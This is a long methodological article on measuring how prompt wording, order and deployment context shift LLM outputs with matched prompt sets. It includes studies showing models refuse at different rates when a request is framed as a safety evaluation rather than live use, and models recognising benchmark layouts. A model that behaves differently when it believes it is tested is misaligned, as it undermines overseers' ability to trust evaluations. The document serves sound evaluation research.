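# Estimating the effects of prompt framing, ordering and context on model outputs with matched designs

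## The question and why near-identical prompts are compared

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, usually an answer to a question or the result of a task. Two prompts that make the same request can get different answers because of features irrelevant to what the user wants, such as the wording, the order of options or documents, or a remark that the exchange is a test. Researchers estimate the size of these effects with matched designs, in which they send the model groups of prompts that share their content but differ in one feature, then compare the answers within each group. Much of the interest comes from safety testing, where developers and regulators treat a model's refusal rate on a benchmark as evidence about ordinary use. That inference fails if the benchmark's phrasing changes what the model does.

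### A prompt has a distribution of answers

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it builds text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest candidate. Each response sampled for a prompt is a run, and the analyst records an outcome for each run, such as 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats this outcome as a random variable; the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, including temperature, determine its distribution. In the refusal example, the expected outcome is the long-run refusal rate for that prompt.

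Randomness often remains at temperature 0, even though the model then always picks the most likely piece of text, which should in principle remove it. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that write web software, included two configurations at temperature 0 that were identical up to the end of the first attempt, yet on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) that attempt passed in one and failed in the other. *FIGS* (2026), which tests conversations for sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), found that rerunning a scenario changed its verdict in about a quarter of pairs, although the overall failure rate held steady because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A changed verdict after a single edit is therefore poor evidence about the edit, since rerunning the original prompt might also have changed it, and the comparison has to be between rates.

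### Splitting the prompt into item and factor

To study one feature of a prompt, the analyst first divides the prompt in two. The item is the content of the request, such as the question, document or task. A non-content factor is a feature that can vary while the request stays the same, and each of its values is a condition. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) separates the two cleanly. In its first experiment, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The two sentences, permitted labels, output format and decoding procedure stay fixed, and only one line of instruction changes. That line is neutral in one condition and directs attention to support, contradiction or uncertainty in the others. Telling the model to "look for a contradiction" arguably changes the request a little, so the line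 between item and factor is partly the analyst's decision, which the analyst needs to justify in each study.

Framing can have a very large effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several model families two logically equivalent versions of a choice between two options and collected 1,640 responses to each version. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% to the other. To test the effect of order, *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of which documents a search agent cites, swapped the positions of two documents in the search results without changing their text.

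Deployment context is the setting a request appears to come from. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented the same tasks as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. One model they tested, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, refused 59.3% of the time in the safety evaluation version, 55.0% in the live interaction version and 47.5% in the standalone version.

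Prompts that share an item and differ in condition form a matched set; a set of two is a matched pair.

### Defining the effect

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same unit (a patient, a pupil, a plot of land) under a treatment and under an alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect of treatment $t$ relative to control $c$ on unit $u$ as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. The definition extends fairly easily to prompts. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) takes a prompt, classifies it as polite or non-polite, creates the opposite version, sends both to GPT-4-Turbo and compares the lengths of the responses.

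Because a model's responses are random, the potential outcome of interest for an item is an expected value. Let $Y_i(c)$ be the outcome of a run on item $i$ under condition $c$, and let $\mu_i(c) = \mathbb{E}[Y_i(c)]$. For a population of $N$ items, the effect on one item and the average effect are

$$\tau_i = \mu_i(1) - \mu_i(0), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau_i .$$

The model version and the decoding settings belong to the definition as well, since a change in either can change every $\mu_i(c)$.

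Holland insists that an effect is always relative to another condition, which is easy to forget when people speak of "the effect of evaluation framing". In Burnat and Davidson's data for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the evaluation frame raised refusals by 11.8 percentage points compared with the neutral frame. The rise was 4.3 points compared with the deployment frame, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance with their 20 items (p = 0.141).

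The average effect also depends on which items are included. If a model already refuses a request 95% of the time, its refusal rate cannot rise by another ten points. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found the same limit when it replayed reworded messages to several AI coaches. A coach that already volunteered the answer in most replies had little room to do so more often. Holland cautions that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about, however carefully it is estimated.

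So researchers need to state which population their estimates cover, including what they excluded. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, uses about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. It excludes enterprise and API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so it describes its production estimates as most representative of that filtered subset.

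### Asking the same unit twice

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland points out that flicking a light switch on and then off shows both outcomes only if we assume temporal stability and causal transience. Temporal stability means that the response to a condition does not depend on when the experimenter applies it. Causal transience means that the first exposure does not change the unit enough to alter the later measurement.

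Transience often fails for people, because a respondent who has just read a question in one wording may well remember it when the other wording arrives. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) analyses designs in which two groups of respondents go through the conditions in opposite orders. Each person's second answer may then contain carryover from the first condition. Pooling the two groups still recovers the average effect if carryover is equal on average in both, but that is an assumption about human memory, and the experimenter cannot erase what a respondent remembers.

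A model called in a new context is much closer to the switch. Its parameters stay the same between calls, so if nothing from the first exchange enters the second prompt, the second answer cannot depend on the first, and transience holds by construction. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which describes the same odds to seven models in terms of gain or of loss, relies on this by issuing every query independently, with no other version of the problem in the context. Transience is no longer guaranteed if both versions are in one conversation, or if a product with a memory feature carries notes from one conversation into the next.

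Temporal stability is less certain, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, acknowledges this problem in its reruns, which took place seven days after the main run. The providers' model names did not specify a version, so any effect of elapsed time could not be separated from sampling noise. Alternating the conditions within one session, instead of finishing one before starting the other, at least keeps such drift from being confounded with the factor.

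Holland's problem still applies to a single run, because no one can learn whether a particular refusal would also have occurred under the other frame. But the analyst can estimate the expected outcome under each frame for the same item by repeating the runs, and more runs reduce the sampling error. If the true refusal rate is 50%, the rate observed in thirty runs has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

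### What goes wrong when the prompts differ

Suppose an analyst has records of a model's answers to four requests. The model refuses the four at quite different rates, and an evaluation frame raises each rate by exactly ten percentage points over a neutral frame. Most runs on requests 1 and 2 use the evaluation frame, while most runs on requests 3 and 4 use the neutral one. Assume there is no sampling noise, so every observed rate equals the true rate.

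| Item | Refusal rate, neutral | Refusal rate, evaluation | Difference (points) | Neutral runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | +10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | +10 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | +10 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | +10 | 90 | 10 |
| Pooled | 64.5% | 30.5% | −34 | 200 | 200 |

The pooled row shows 61 refusals in 200 evaluation runs and 129 in 200 neutral runs. The evaluation frame makes the model refuse more often on every item, but an analyst who saw only the pooled row would conclude that it makes the model far more compliant. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

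Holland's algebra locates the error. He calls the raw difference between groups the prima facie causal effect and shows that, when the effect is the same for every unit, it equals the true effect plus a second term: the difference the two groups would have shown had both received the control condition. Here the evaluation runs fell mostly on items that the model seldom refuses. Under a neutral frame that same mix of items would have had a refusal rate of (90×10 + 90×20 + 10×60 + 10×80)/200 = 20.5%. So

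$$-34 = 10 + (20.5 - 64.5).$$

The bracketed term, −44 points, reflects which items landed in which group and has nothing to do with the frame. Collecting more runs in the same proportions would not shrink it, and would only make the analyst more certain of the −34 figure.

Random assignment of items to conditions removes the bracketed term on average, and Holland calls reliance on group averages the statistical solution to his problem. With few items, though, chance can still produce unbalanced groups. If items 1 and 2 happened to go to the evaluation frame and items 3 and 4 to the neutral one, the comparison would be 25% against 70%. A matched design runs every item in both conditions and takes the difference within each set, which cancels whatever the set's prompts have in common. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers about images, treats paired changes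 as its primary result because a raw average can mix the effect of an intervention with differences between models. Queries also differ substantially from one another even when the prompt around them is fixed, as *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Where run counts are uneven, as in the table, a regression with set fixed effects (a separate intercept for each matched set) keeps the comparison within sets.

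Unbalanced comparisons are fairly common in real studies too. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines an AI agent that helps people reflect on their careers. The researchers rewrote the agent's standing instructions between two studies because participants had found it repetitive, and the second study also had a different sample of people. The paper therefore treats differences in the agent's behaviour between the studies as descriptive, since the new instructions, the different sample or both could have caused them.

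Comparisons of benchmark prompts with real user prompts have a similar weakness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested whether models can tell the two apart, then repeated the test with each purpose presented in each format. Two models' scores fell from 0.676 and 0.644 to 0.508 and 0.491, where 0.5 is chance, because they had been recognising the layout of benchmark questions.

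The bracketed term cancels only to the extent that the prompts match. A prompt clone is identical to its partner except for the factor. A near-duplicate is close in wording or meaning but has other differences, each of which can reintroduce a small version of the bracketed term. Even with clones, the factor itself may not explain a difference in output, because changing it means changing words, and models react to changed words in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%.

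### Who controls the prompts

How closely two prompts can be matched depends on where they come from. Analysts have the most control when they write both versions themselves. Burnat and Davidson crossed 20 items with two paraphrases and three frames and ran each prompt seven times, which gave 840 responses per model and covered every combination. However, the population in such a study is limited to the prompts the analyst chose to write or collect, and theirs is small enough that they call the study a pilot. Analysts who pick their own items may also be tempted to keep adding more until an effect appears. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) prevented this by fixing its 18 pairs of questions before the first run and adding none after seeing the pilot results.

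An analyst can instead take real prompts and rerun them with one feature changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?*, mostly with WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with chatbots. One user's script contained a random-number function with parameters named max and min, and the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 runs. When the parameters were renamed a and b, which doesn't change the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The effect is convincing for this prompt, but it doesn't show how much parameter names matter in general, because the pipeline is designed to find surprising behaviour and the paper presents the most informative of the edits tried.

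Rerunning longer conversations requires more controls because a model's reply depends on everything before it. *CITECHOICE* rebuilds the complete recorded conversation with live search off. Before each call, software compares the edited transcript with the original and stops the trial if any field has changed without being declared. All 452 trials passed this check. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors* keeps the real history and rewrites a single utterance, after attempts to simulate whole participants produced conversations unlike the human ones.

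The comparison is hardest when the analyst has only logs, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model or because a rerun cannot reproduce the outcome, such as what the user did next. Users chose the wording themselves, and people who phrase things differently may also be asking for different things. This is the same problem as in the lopsided table, but with unknown refusal rates. Matching on repeated text may not solve it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counted a WildChat conversation as templated if its first 500 characters opened at least 100 conversations, and found that such conversations make up 39% of the 4.8-million-conversation release, with one template occurring about 200,000 times. Conversations with the same opening may still be different items, since the actual request may come later. The analyst has to match near-duplicates across conditions and argue that the remaining differences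 between them do not affect the outcome.

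## Building matched sets of prompts and checking the assumptions

Analysts who can write or edit the prompts avoid most of that argument, because they can build each set so that little besides the factor varies. They have to make most decisions before the first run, because any choice about which items to keep or which wording to prefer once responses are in can select for an effect, even unintentionally.

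### Constructing the sets

Building a matched set starts with choosing the items, because they determine the population that the average effect describes. Burnat and Davidson plan to draw 480 items for their full study, 120 from each of four strata: openly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to argue a model out of its safety rules) and other policy conflicts, ambiguous cases, and harmless requests. They balance each stratum by difficulty, measured by how often a reference model refuses the item under the neutral frame, so that the sample isn't full of requests the model always refuses. The analyst should not reuse those sorting runs as outcome data. Some items land in the hardest tier because of a chance refusal, and the model would refuse them less often on a rerun even under the same frame, so comparing another frame with the sorting runs would make that frame appear to lower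 refusals.

The next step is to write a wrapper, the fixed text around the request, and vary only one slot in it. Burnat and Davidson change only the clause that names the safety evaluation, the live interaction or the standalone request, and keep everything else the same, including the speaker and message role. Chat models receive messages labelled as coming from the developer or the user, and developer messages normally take priority. If the evaluation frame were in a developer message and the deployment frame in a user message, the comparison would partly measure the effect of the message role's authority.

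Rewriting the whole prompt for each frame gives up this control. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) built 653 matched sets of ambiguous requests for support, each with a base version and five rewrites in frames such as formal documentation or institutional responsibility. They predicted the style of a model's response from its internal states and found that surface wording explained a substantial part of the signal. Differences in responses are harder to attribute to the frame when more of the vocabulary changes with it.

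Length and format should stay constant too, but they drift easily. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that locate the step where an AI agent went wrong. Its rewrites were meant to preserve meaning, but they lengthened the average text from 39.5 to 40.9 words in one condition and from 55.1 to 56.9 in another. These differences are probably too small to matter, but both are increases, so averaging over items doesn't remove them.

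Sometimes the analyst can use exactly the same words in both prompts and change only their order. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives judge models preferences between animals, pairs "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." with "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." When a condition has to add text, the analyst can compare it with a sham edit of the same length in the same position. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) used shams to study wrong answers from systems that retrieve documents before answering. Compared with shams, adding supporting evidence still had an effect of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 27), so a longer prompt alone did not explain the benefit.

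A neutral condition shows which of two frames is responsible for a difference between them. The base version of OLMo-3, before instruction training, refused 25.7% of the time under Burnat and Davidson's evaluation frame and 36.4% under their deployment frame. The neutral rate was also 25.7%, so the deployment frame raised refusals. Without the neutral condition, an analyst might conclude that the evaluation frame lowered them. The wording of the neutral condition, "a standalone request", could still have an effect of its own. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses a neutral sentence in which the model has read about an animal, which keeps the animal's name in the prompt and drops only the attitude towards it.

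The analyst then writes at least two paraphrases of each item and puts every paraphrase in every condition, which statisticians call crossing. One of Burnat and Davidson's harmless items asks for a two-paragraph summary of the plot of *Pride and Prejudice*, and its paraphrase asks for a two-paragraph synopsis. Two paraphrases under three frames make a matched set of six prompts. The analyst compares frames within each paraphrase and averages the differences, so the result depends less on any one wording of the request. The difference between paraphrases also provides the paraphrase baseline, which the analyst can later compare with the frame's effect.

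Before the main runs, the analyst writes down the outcomes, comparisons, exclusion rules and statistical model. A plan made slightly late is still useful if the analyst discloses when it was made. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) discloses fixing the primary test after seeing preliminary results from an earlier judge model but before the final round of scoring.

### Auditing equivalence

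Paraphrases that look alike can still differ in what they request, so someone has to judge whether they are the same item. Burnat and Davidson treat two prompts as equivalent if a fully cooperative model would have essentially the same acceptable answers to both and a fully cautious model would refuse both. Their raters check whether the two versions have the same intent, difficulty, expected refusal decision and content in a compliant answer. They combine these into a score from 1 to 5, where 4 or higher counts as equivalent. In one pair that scores 4, the first question is at what blood alcohol concentration people are typically unsafe to drive, and the second is which concentrations correlate with impaired driving. The second question invites a longer answer covering several levels, but the factual request is close enough for the analysis.

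Raters should not see which condition a prompt belongs to, because a rater who knows that it belongs to the evaluation frame may judge it by the result they expect. Burnat and Davidson's full plan hides the frame text from three independent annotators. A separate pass then checks that the versions differ only in the approved slot. Rating the prompts before any responses exist further protects against bias. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators finished their work before any agent ran, and nobody told them what rate of agreement to expect. After their review, 319 of 328 pairs (97.3%) counted as preserving the task.

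Automatic checks are cheaper but less reliable. A common one compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average embedding similarity of 0.93 between its prompt variants, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but human raters scored the same variants' equivalence at an average of 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the 0.93 would probably expect the variants to be closer to equivalent than the raters judged them.

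A filter can also let through many bad pairs. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests robots on reworded instructions that had passed both a language-model judge and an embedding filter. One of the researchers checked 240 pairs without knowing their paraphrase types and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. The true share is uncertain, because the criterion was strict and the only annotator knew the hypotheses. In one group of tasks, rewording lowered a robot model's success rate by 55.8 points on the pairs judged to change the task and by 31.8 points on those judged equivalent. Pooling the two sets would exaggerate the model's sensitivity to wording, because some of the drop came from following a different instruction.

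Using a language model as the auditor can distort the sample in the other direction. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of Dutch sentences that test knowledge of grammar. Among the pairs that human raters supported, those the validating model flagged as faulty were 13.4 points harder for language models than those it accepted, and they were harder for all ten models tested. Judging requests is a different task from judging grammar, but it carries the same risk that an auditor will change the population of items by removing the pairs it finds difficult.

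Burnat and Davidson's pilot has this weakness, since a language model scored the pairs in place of the annotators. The model gave 13 of the 20 pairs a score of 4 and the other seven a score of 5. The two main findings had the same direction when Burnat and Davidson analyzed only those seven. They also commit to repeating the full study's analysis at looser and stricter thresholds, and will treat a conclusion that changes with the threshold as unstable.

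### The assumptions and their failures

Even a carefully built set supports a causal estimate only under certain assumptions. The most basic is that the item is the same in all conditions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studied whether models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when the grading instruction is reworded. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that made the same judgement both times would answer yes under one wording and no under the other. This made every judge appear less stable than it was. Their software now checks that paired templates allow the same answers and attach the same meaning to each. As they acknowledge, these checks can't show that two instructions call for the same judgement, so a person still has to read them. Equivalence depends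 on the templates and not on the 880 items, so with five templates for each task, there are at most ten pairs per task to read.

The factor also has to be defined well enough that everyone can tell what changed. Burnat and Davidson's phrase "internal safety evaluation" mentions both a test and safety, and a model might react to either, so an edit that adds the phrase is a compound treatment. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* replaced an earlier historical framing with a prompt that cast the model as a survey respondent, though it could have combined the two. Comparing those prompts would mix the effect of adding one frame with the effect of removing the other. A useful check is to ask a reader who doesn't know the results to list every difference between the two versions.

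Unless the study is about question order, runs must not affect one another, so each needs its own context, with any memory feature switched off. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked simulated survey respondents each of several questions in a separate branch, so that no answer could influence another. An analyst can test whether a product isolates its sessions by planting an unusual word in one run and asking for it in the next.

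The model version and sampling settings have to be the same in every condition. Huang couldn't pin model versions, relied on an intermediary service that may have ignored the requested temperature, and got different estimates from two batches of the same simulator. A wrong setting can also hide an effect. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a misconfigured decoding parameter made a judge's verdicts on the same prompt differ so often that the noise could have hidden the whole effect of rewording. Nothing in the output revealed the mistake. They now send every prompt twice without changes, and don't interpret a judge's result on a task if its two verdicts agree less than 90% of the time. Spreading these repeats across batches would also reveal a change in model version from one batch to another.

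Scoring has to work the same way in every condition, which is easy to overlook when another model does the scoring. A judge that is given the evaluation frame might be influenced by it, so Burnat and Davidson remove the frame before passing on the request and the response. But when a response was empty, their second judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, was still given the harmful request, and it labelled 45% of the empty responses unsafe. About half of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's responses to the more harmful items were empty. A frame that produced more empty responses than another would therefore have appeared more dangerous just because of this scoring error. Burnat and Davidson corrected the error by counting every empty response as safe. A more general check is to have people score a sample from each condition without knowing the frame, then compare the judge's error rates between conditions.

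Each item must also make sense in every condition. The survey-respondent prompt in the question-order study named a reference year, so the researchers used it only for the eight of 18 question pairs tied to a particular year. Averaging over 18 pairs in one condition and eight in the other would compare different items, so the comparison must use only those eight, and its result applies only to them. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, and it is much harder to meet in conversation logs, where users choose the prompts.

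### Making a missing clone from a real prompt

Real prompts rarely come in matched pairs, but the analyst can create a match for a prompt while the model is still available. A template gives the most control because it replaces one marked phrase and leaves the rest unchanged. But many features, such as politeness or apparent expertise, are spread through a whole message. A language model can rewrite the message more naturally, though it makes more incidental changes. In a long conversation, later replies may no longer fit an early message once it has been edited, so it's simplest to edit the final user message.

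Karvonen and colleagues automated this approach. For each evaluation run, they sent about 4,700 prompts, mostly from WildChat, to a target model and sampled 30 responses to each. To limit WildChat's repeated templates, they kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flagged any unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time. It also wrote one fixed yes-or-no question to detect the behaviour. An agent then tried roughly 10 to 15 edits of the prompt, with 30 new responses for each, and a separate model answered the fixed question for every response. Each completed investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees.

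Some causes were hard to guess. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by 15 or less. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,637 remained after the researchers removed vague explanations and balanced the true and false claims. Two further checks, each keeping roughly 90% of claims, left 1,294. In one, a model that did not know the outcome flagged edits that had changed several things at once. In the other, an agent made the edit again from its description, and the researchers dropped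 the claim if the result did not recur. Even some effects as large as 50 points depended on exactly how the edit was implemented.

When tested on the claims, none of three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict which edits would matter, compared with reading the conversation alone. Training a model on the claims improved its predictions about its own behaviour, including in settings outside the training data. A different model trained on the same data predicted equally well, so the first model did not appear to have special access to its own workings.

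The claims are less suitable for estimating how often, or how strongly, a feature matters. The pipeline selects for surprising behaviour, and balancing the true and false claims hides how often edits have an effect. The measured effects are also somewhat inflated because the baseline rate comes from the same 30 responses in which the screener noticed the behaviour. That rate will tend to be too high, so part of any fall would appear even if the original prompt were rerun unchanged. Measuring the baseline on a fresh batch of responses to the original prompt would remove this bias. To estimate an average effect, an analyst would choose the prompts and the edit before seeing any responses, then apply that edit to every prompt.

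### When an edit changes what the model infers

A deeper objection to rerunning an edited prompt is that the edit can also change what the model infers about the user and the situation. A prompt leaves most of these facts unstated, and a model infers some of them from the text. If an edit changes those inferences along with the feature it targets, the two runs differ in more than the analyst intended.

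Lin and colleagues develop this argument for experiments in which language models simulate human participants. They give a model a short description, such as a 30-year-old man, and have it talk to one of two health coaches. The model may simulate a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The two simulated men start from the same description but are effectively different people by the time they rate their coaches. In a real trial, the participant's fitness would have been fixed before he met either coach.

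Write $A$ for the condition, $L$ for the attributes stated in the prompt, $X$ for the unstated ones and $Y$ for the outcome. The average response under condition $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\; P(X=x \mid A=a, L).$$

A randomised trial with people would have $P(X=x \mid L)$ as its last factor, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people. In the simulation, the mix depends on $a$, so the observed difference equals the effect on a fixed population plus a selection bias, the change in outcome due only to the changed mix. The bias can enlarge or shrink the apparent effect. Lin and colleagues trace it to training data in which different kinds of people encounter different treatments, so that a treatment is evidence about the person. They credit Gui and Toubia with reporting signs of the problem in simulated economic experiments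 in 2023.

To detect this problem, they ask the simulated person about things the treatment could not change in a human. In one experiment, the model plays a respondent of a given age and sex, reads a statement for or against making border security a priority, and then answers questions about its race, citizenship and politics. Across 100 personas, with 30 trials each for most models, the distributions of these answers differed substantially between the two statements. A change in reported race is stronger evidence of the problem than a change in other political priorities, because a statement about immigration can't change a person's race but might shift what they say about those priorities.

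The researchers then added more attributes to the description, keeping them identical in both conditions. In the survey experiment this eventually reduced the differences, although region, income, education and marital status at first increased them for several models. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome worked better. In simulated conversations about books and films, the method helped many models but did little for others, notably GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed over the first rounds and then stabilized, as would be expected if the changing mix of people had been distorting them.

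An ordinary prompt has no simulated participant, but the same arithmetic applies to the user whom the model imagines. Suppose a model simplifies its explanation 60% of the time if it takes the user for a child and 20% of the time if it takes the user for an adult, regardless of spelling. With correct spelling it infers a child 10% of the time, and with spelling mistakes 50% of the time. The rates of simplified answers are then

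$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 24\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%.$$

Spelling mistakes raise simplification by 16 points, but they have no effect when the imagined user is held fixed. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the entire increase is selection bias.

The best reply to this objection is that the 16 points are still a real effect of the text on the model. The analyst chose the spelling, so no writer's age influenced it. The model's guess about age results from the edit, which makes it a mediator, a step through which the edit acts. It would be a confounder only if it had influenced which version the model received. Lin and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they want to learn about people, whose attributes exist before any treatment. For a question about the model's behaviour, rerunning the model with the edited prompt is a clean intervention.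 The objection still applies to how the analyst describes the result. "Spelling mistakes lead this model to simplify" is correct, but "the model understands misspelt text less well" does not follow.

An analyst who does want the effect without such guesses can state the attribute in both versions, for instance by adding that the user is 35. This changes the item slightly and narrows the population. The model may also not treat the statement as certain, and Lin and colleagues warn that describing an attribute in a prompt only approximates holding it constant. The analyst can also ask the model, in a separate branch, to estimate the user's age. A difference between conditions would show that the change in the prompt affects the model's estimate, though the estimate it states may not be the one that shaped its answer.

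The inference is often part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate. An evaluation frame matters largely because it may lead a model to infer that it is being tested, so holding that inference constant would remove the effect under study. Likewise, a developer studying how the model treats adults who spell badly needs the full 16 points, because those users would receive the simpler answers.

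Other inferences are accidents of the experimenter's wording. For example, describing a request as part of a "safety" test may suggest that the request is dangerous, while describing it as part of a geometry test would not. An inference belongs in the estimated effect of a factor if it would also arise when the factor occurs in ordinary use. If the model infers from bad spelling that real users are younger, the estimated effect of bad spelling should include that inference, but the estimated effect of testing should not include a suggestion of danger that comes from one phrase in the wrapper. Wording the factor in several ways helps to distinguish the two cases, because an effect that depends on an accidental cue should weaken or disappear in versions without that cue.

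## Estimating the effect within matched sets

The simplest estimate of a factor's effect is an average of differences. For each item, the analyst takes the average outcome under one condition and subtracts the average outcome under the other. With $m$ matched sets, and $\bar y_{i1}$ and $\bar y_{i0}$ for item $i$'s averages under the evaluation and neutral frames, the mean within-set difference is

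$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\bar y_{i1}-\bar y_{i0}).$$

Suppose a model refuses three items in 20%, 50% and 90% of neutral runs, and in 35%, 60% and 95% of evaluation runs. The differences are 15, 10 and 5 percentage points, and the estimate is their mean, 10 points. Each item counts equally, however many runs it has, as in the average effect $\tau$ defined earlier.

### The same estimate as a regression

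Most studies report a regression instead, because it copes more easily with several conditions and additional variables. The usual equation is

$$y_{if} = a_i + b'z_f + e_{if}.$$

Here $y_{if}$ is the outcome for item $i$ under condition $f$, and $a_i$ is the set fixed effect, the item's own intercept. The list $z_f$ contains a 0 or 1 for each non-neutral condition, $b$ contains the effects of those conditions relative to neutral, and $e_{if}$ is everything else, including sampling noise.

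With two conditions and one run in each, a matched set gives two equations:

$$y_{i1} = a_i + b + e_{i1}, \qquad y_{i0} = a_i + e_{i0}.$$

Their average is $\bar y_i = a_i + b/2 + \bar e_i$. Subtracting it from each gives

$$y_{i1}-\bar y_i = \tfrac{b}{2} + (e_{i1}-\bar e_i), \qquad y_{i0}-\bar y_i = -\tfrac{b}{2} + (e_{i0}-\bar e_i),$$

and the intercept $a_i$ has dropped out. This step is called demeaning, and least squares on the demeaned data is the within estimator. The demeaned condition indicator is $+\tfrac12$ for the evaluation run and $-\tfrac12$ for the neutral run. If $d_i = y_{i1}-y_{i0}$, the demeaned outcomes are $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. Least squares divides the sum of the products of indicator and outcome by the sum of the squared indicators, so

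$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i \left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{d_i}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{d_i}{2}\right)}{\sum_i\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac14\right)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i ,$$

which is the mean paired difference again. With more conditions, each run equally often on every item, each coefficient is the average difference from the neutral condition.

In a balanced design like this, leaving out the intercepts doesn't change the estimate, because every item contributes equally to both sides of the comparison. For example, in *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, and each with and without a request to explain the answer. Every model answered all four versions of every problem five times. The coefficient on the irrelevant passage was −0.1235 without an intercept for each problem and −0.1234 with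 one, a loss of about 12 percentage points in accuracy. The two estimates differ only because 198 of the 45,600 planned responses were missing.

The intercepts still explain much of the variation in outcomes. Average accuracy on versions without the passage ranged from 0.3% on one problem to 98.7% on another, and adding the intercepts raised the share of variance the regression explains from 9.8% to 37.5%. An increase of that size would normally shrink the standard error by about a sixth. But the standard error Akimitsu reports is 0.0267 in both regressions, because it is clustered by problem and by model and so already accounts for the pairing.

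The analyst also has to decide what counts as a set. Using one intercept for each of the 120 combinations of problem and explanation request again gives an estimate of −0.1234. The effect would be impossible to estimate with an intercept for each of the 240 versions, because the presence of the passage doesn't vary between runs of the same version, so the intercepts would absorb all the variation in the factor.

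### An application to company filings

Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) used the same regression in *The Analyst in the Prompt* to find out where in a system an effect arises. They gave twelve models excerpts from 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that large US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each filing, a model returned two scores between −1 (pessimistic about the company) and +1 (optimistic). The personalised score was allowed to reflect the user's aims, but the evidence score was meant to be a neutral reading, and the instructions said it must not depend on the user.

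The filing is the item and the persona in the prompt is the factor. The neutral condition was a careful financial analyst, and there were nine other personas, including a short seller (who profits when a share price falls), a risk manager and a long-only investor (who profits only when prices rise). The researchers ran the comparison in three set-ups:

- **Persona retrieval:** the persona influenced both the search for excerpts and the prompt in which the model read them.
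- **Neutral retrieval:** a neutral search chose the excerpts once for each filing, so every persona read exactly the same text.
- **Memory:** the model read those same excerpts as the neutral analyst, but the prompt described the user as having a similar outlook to one of the personas, as if from past conversations.

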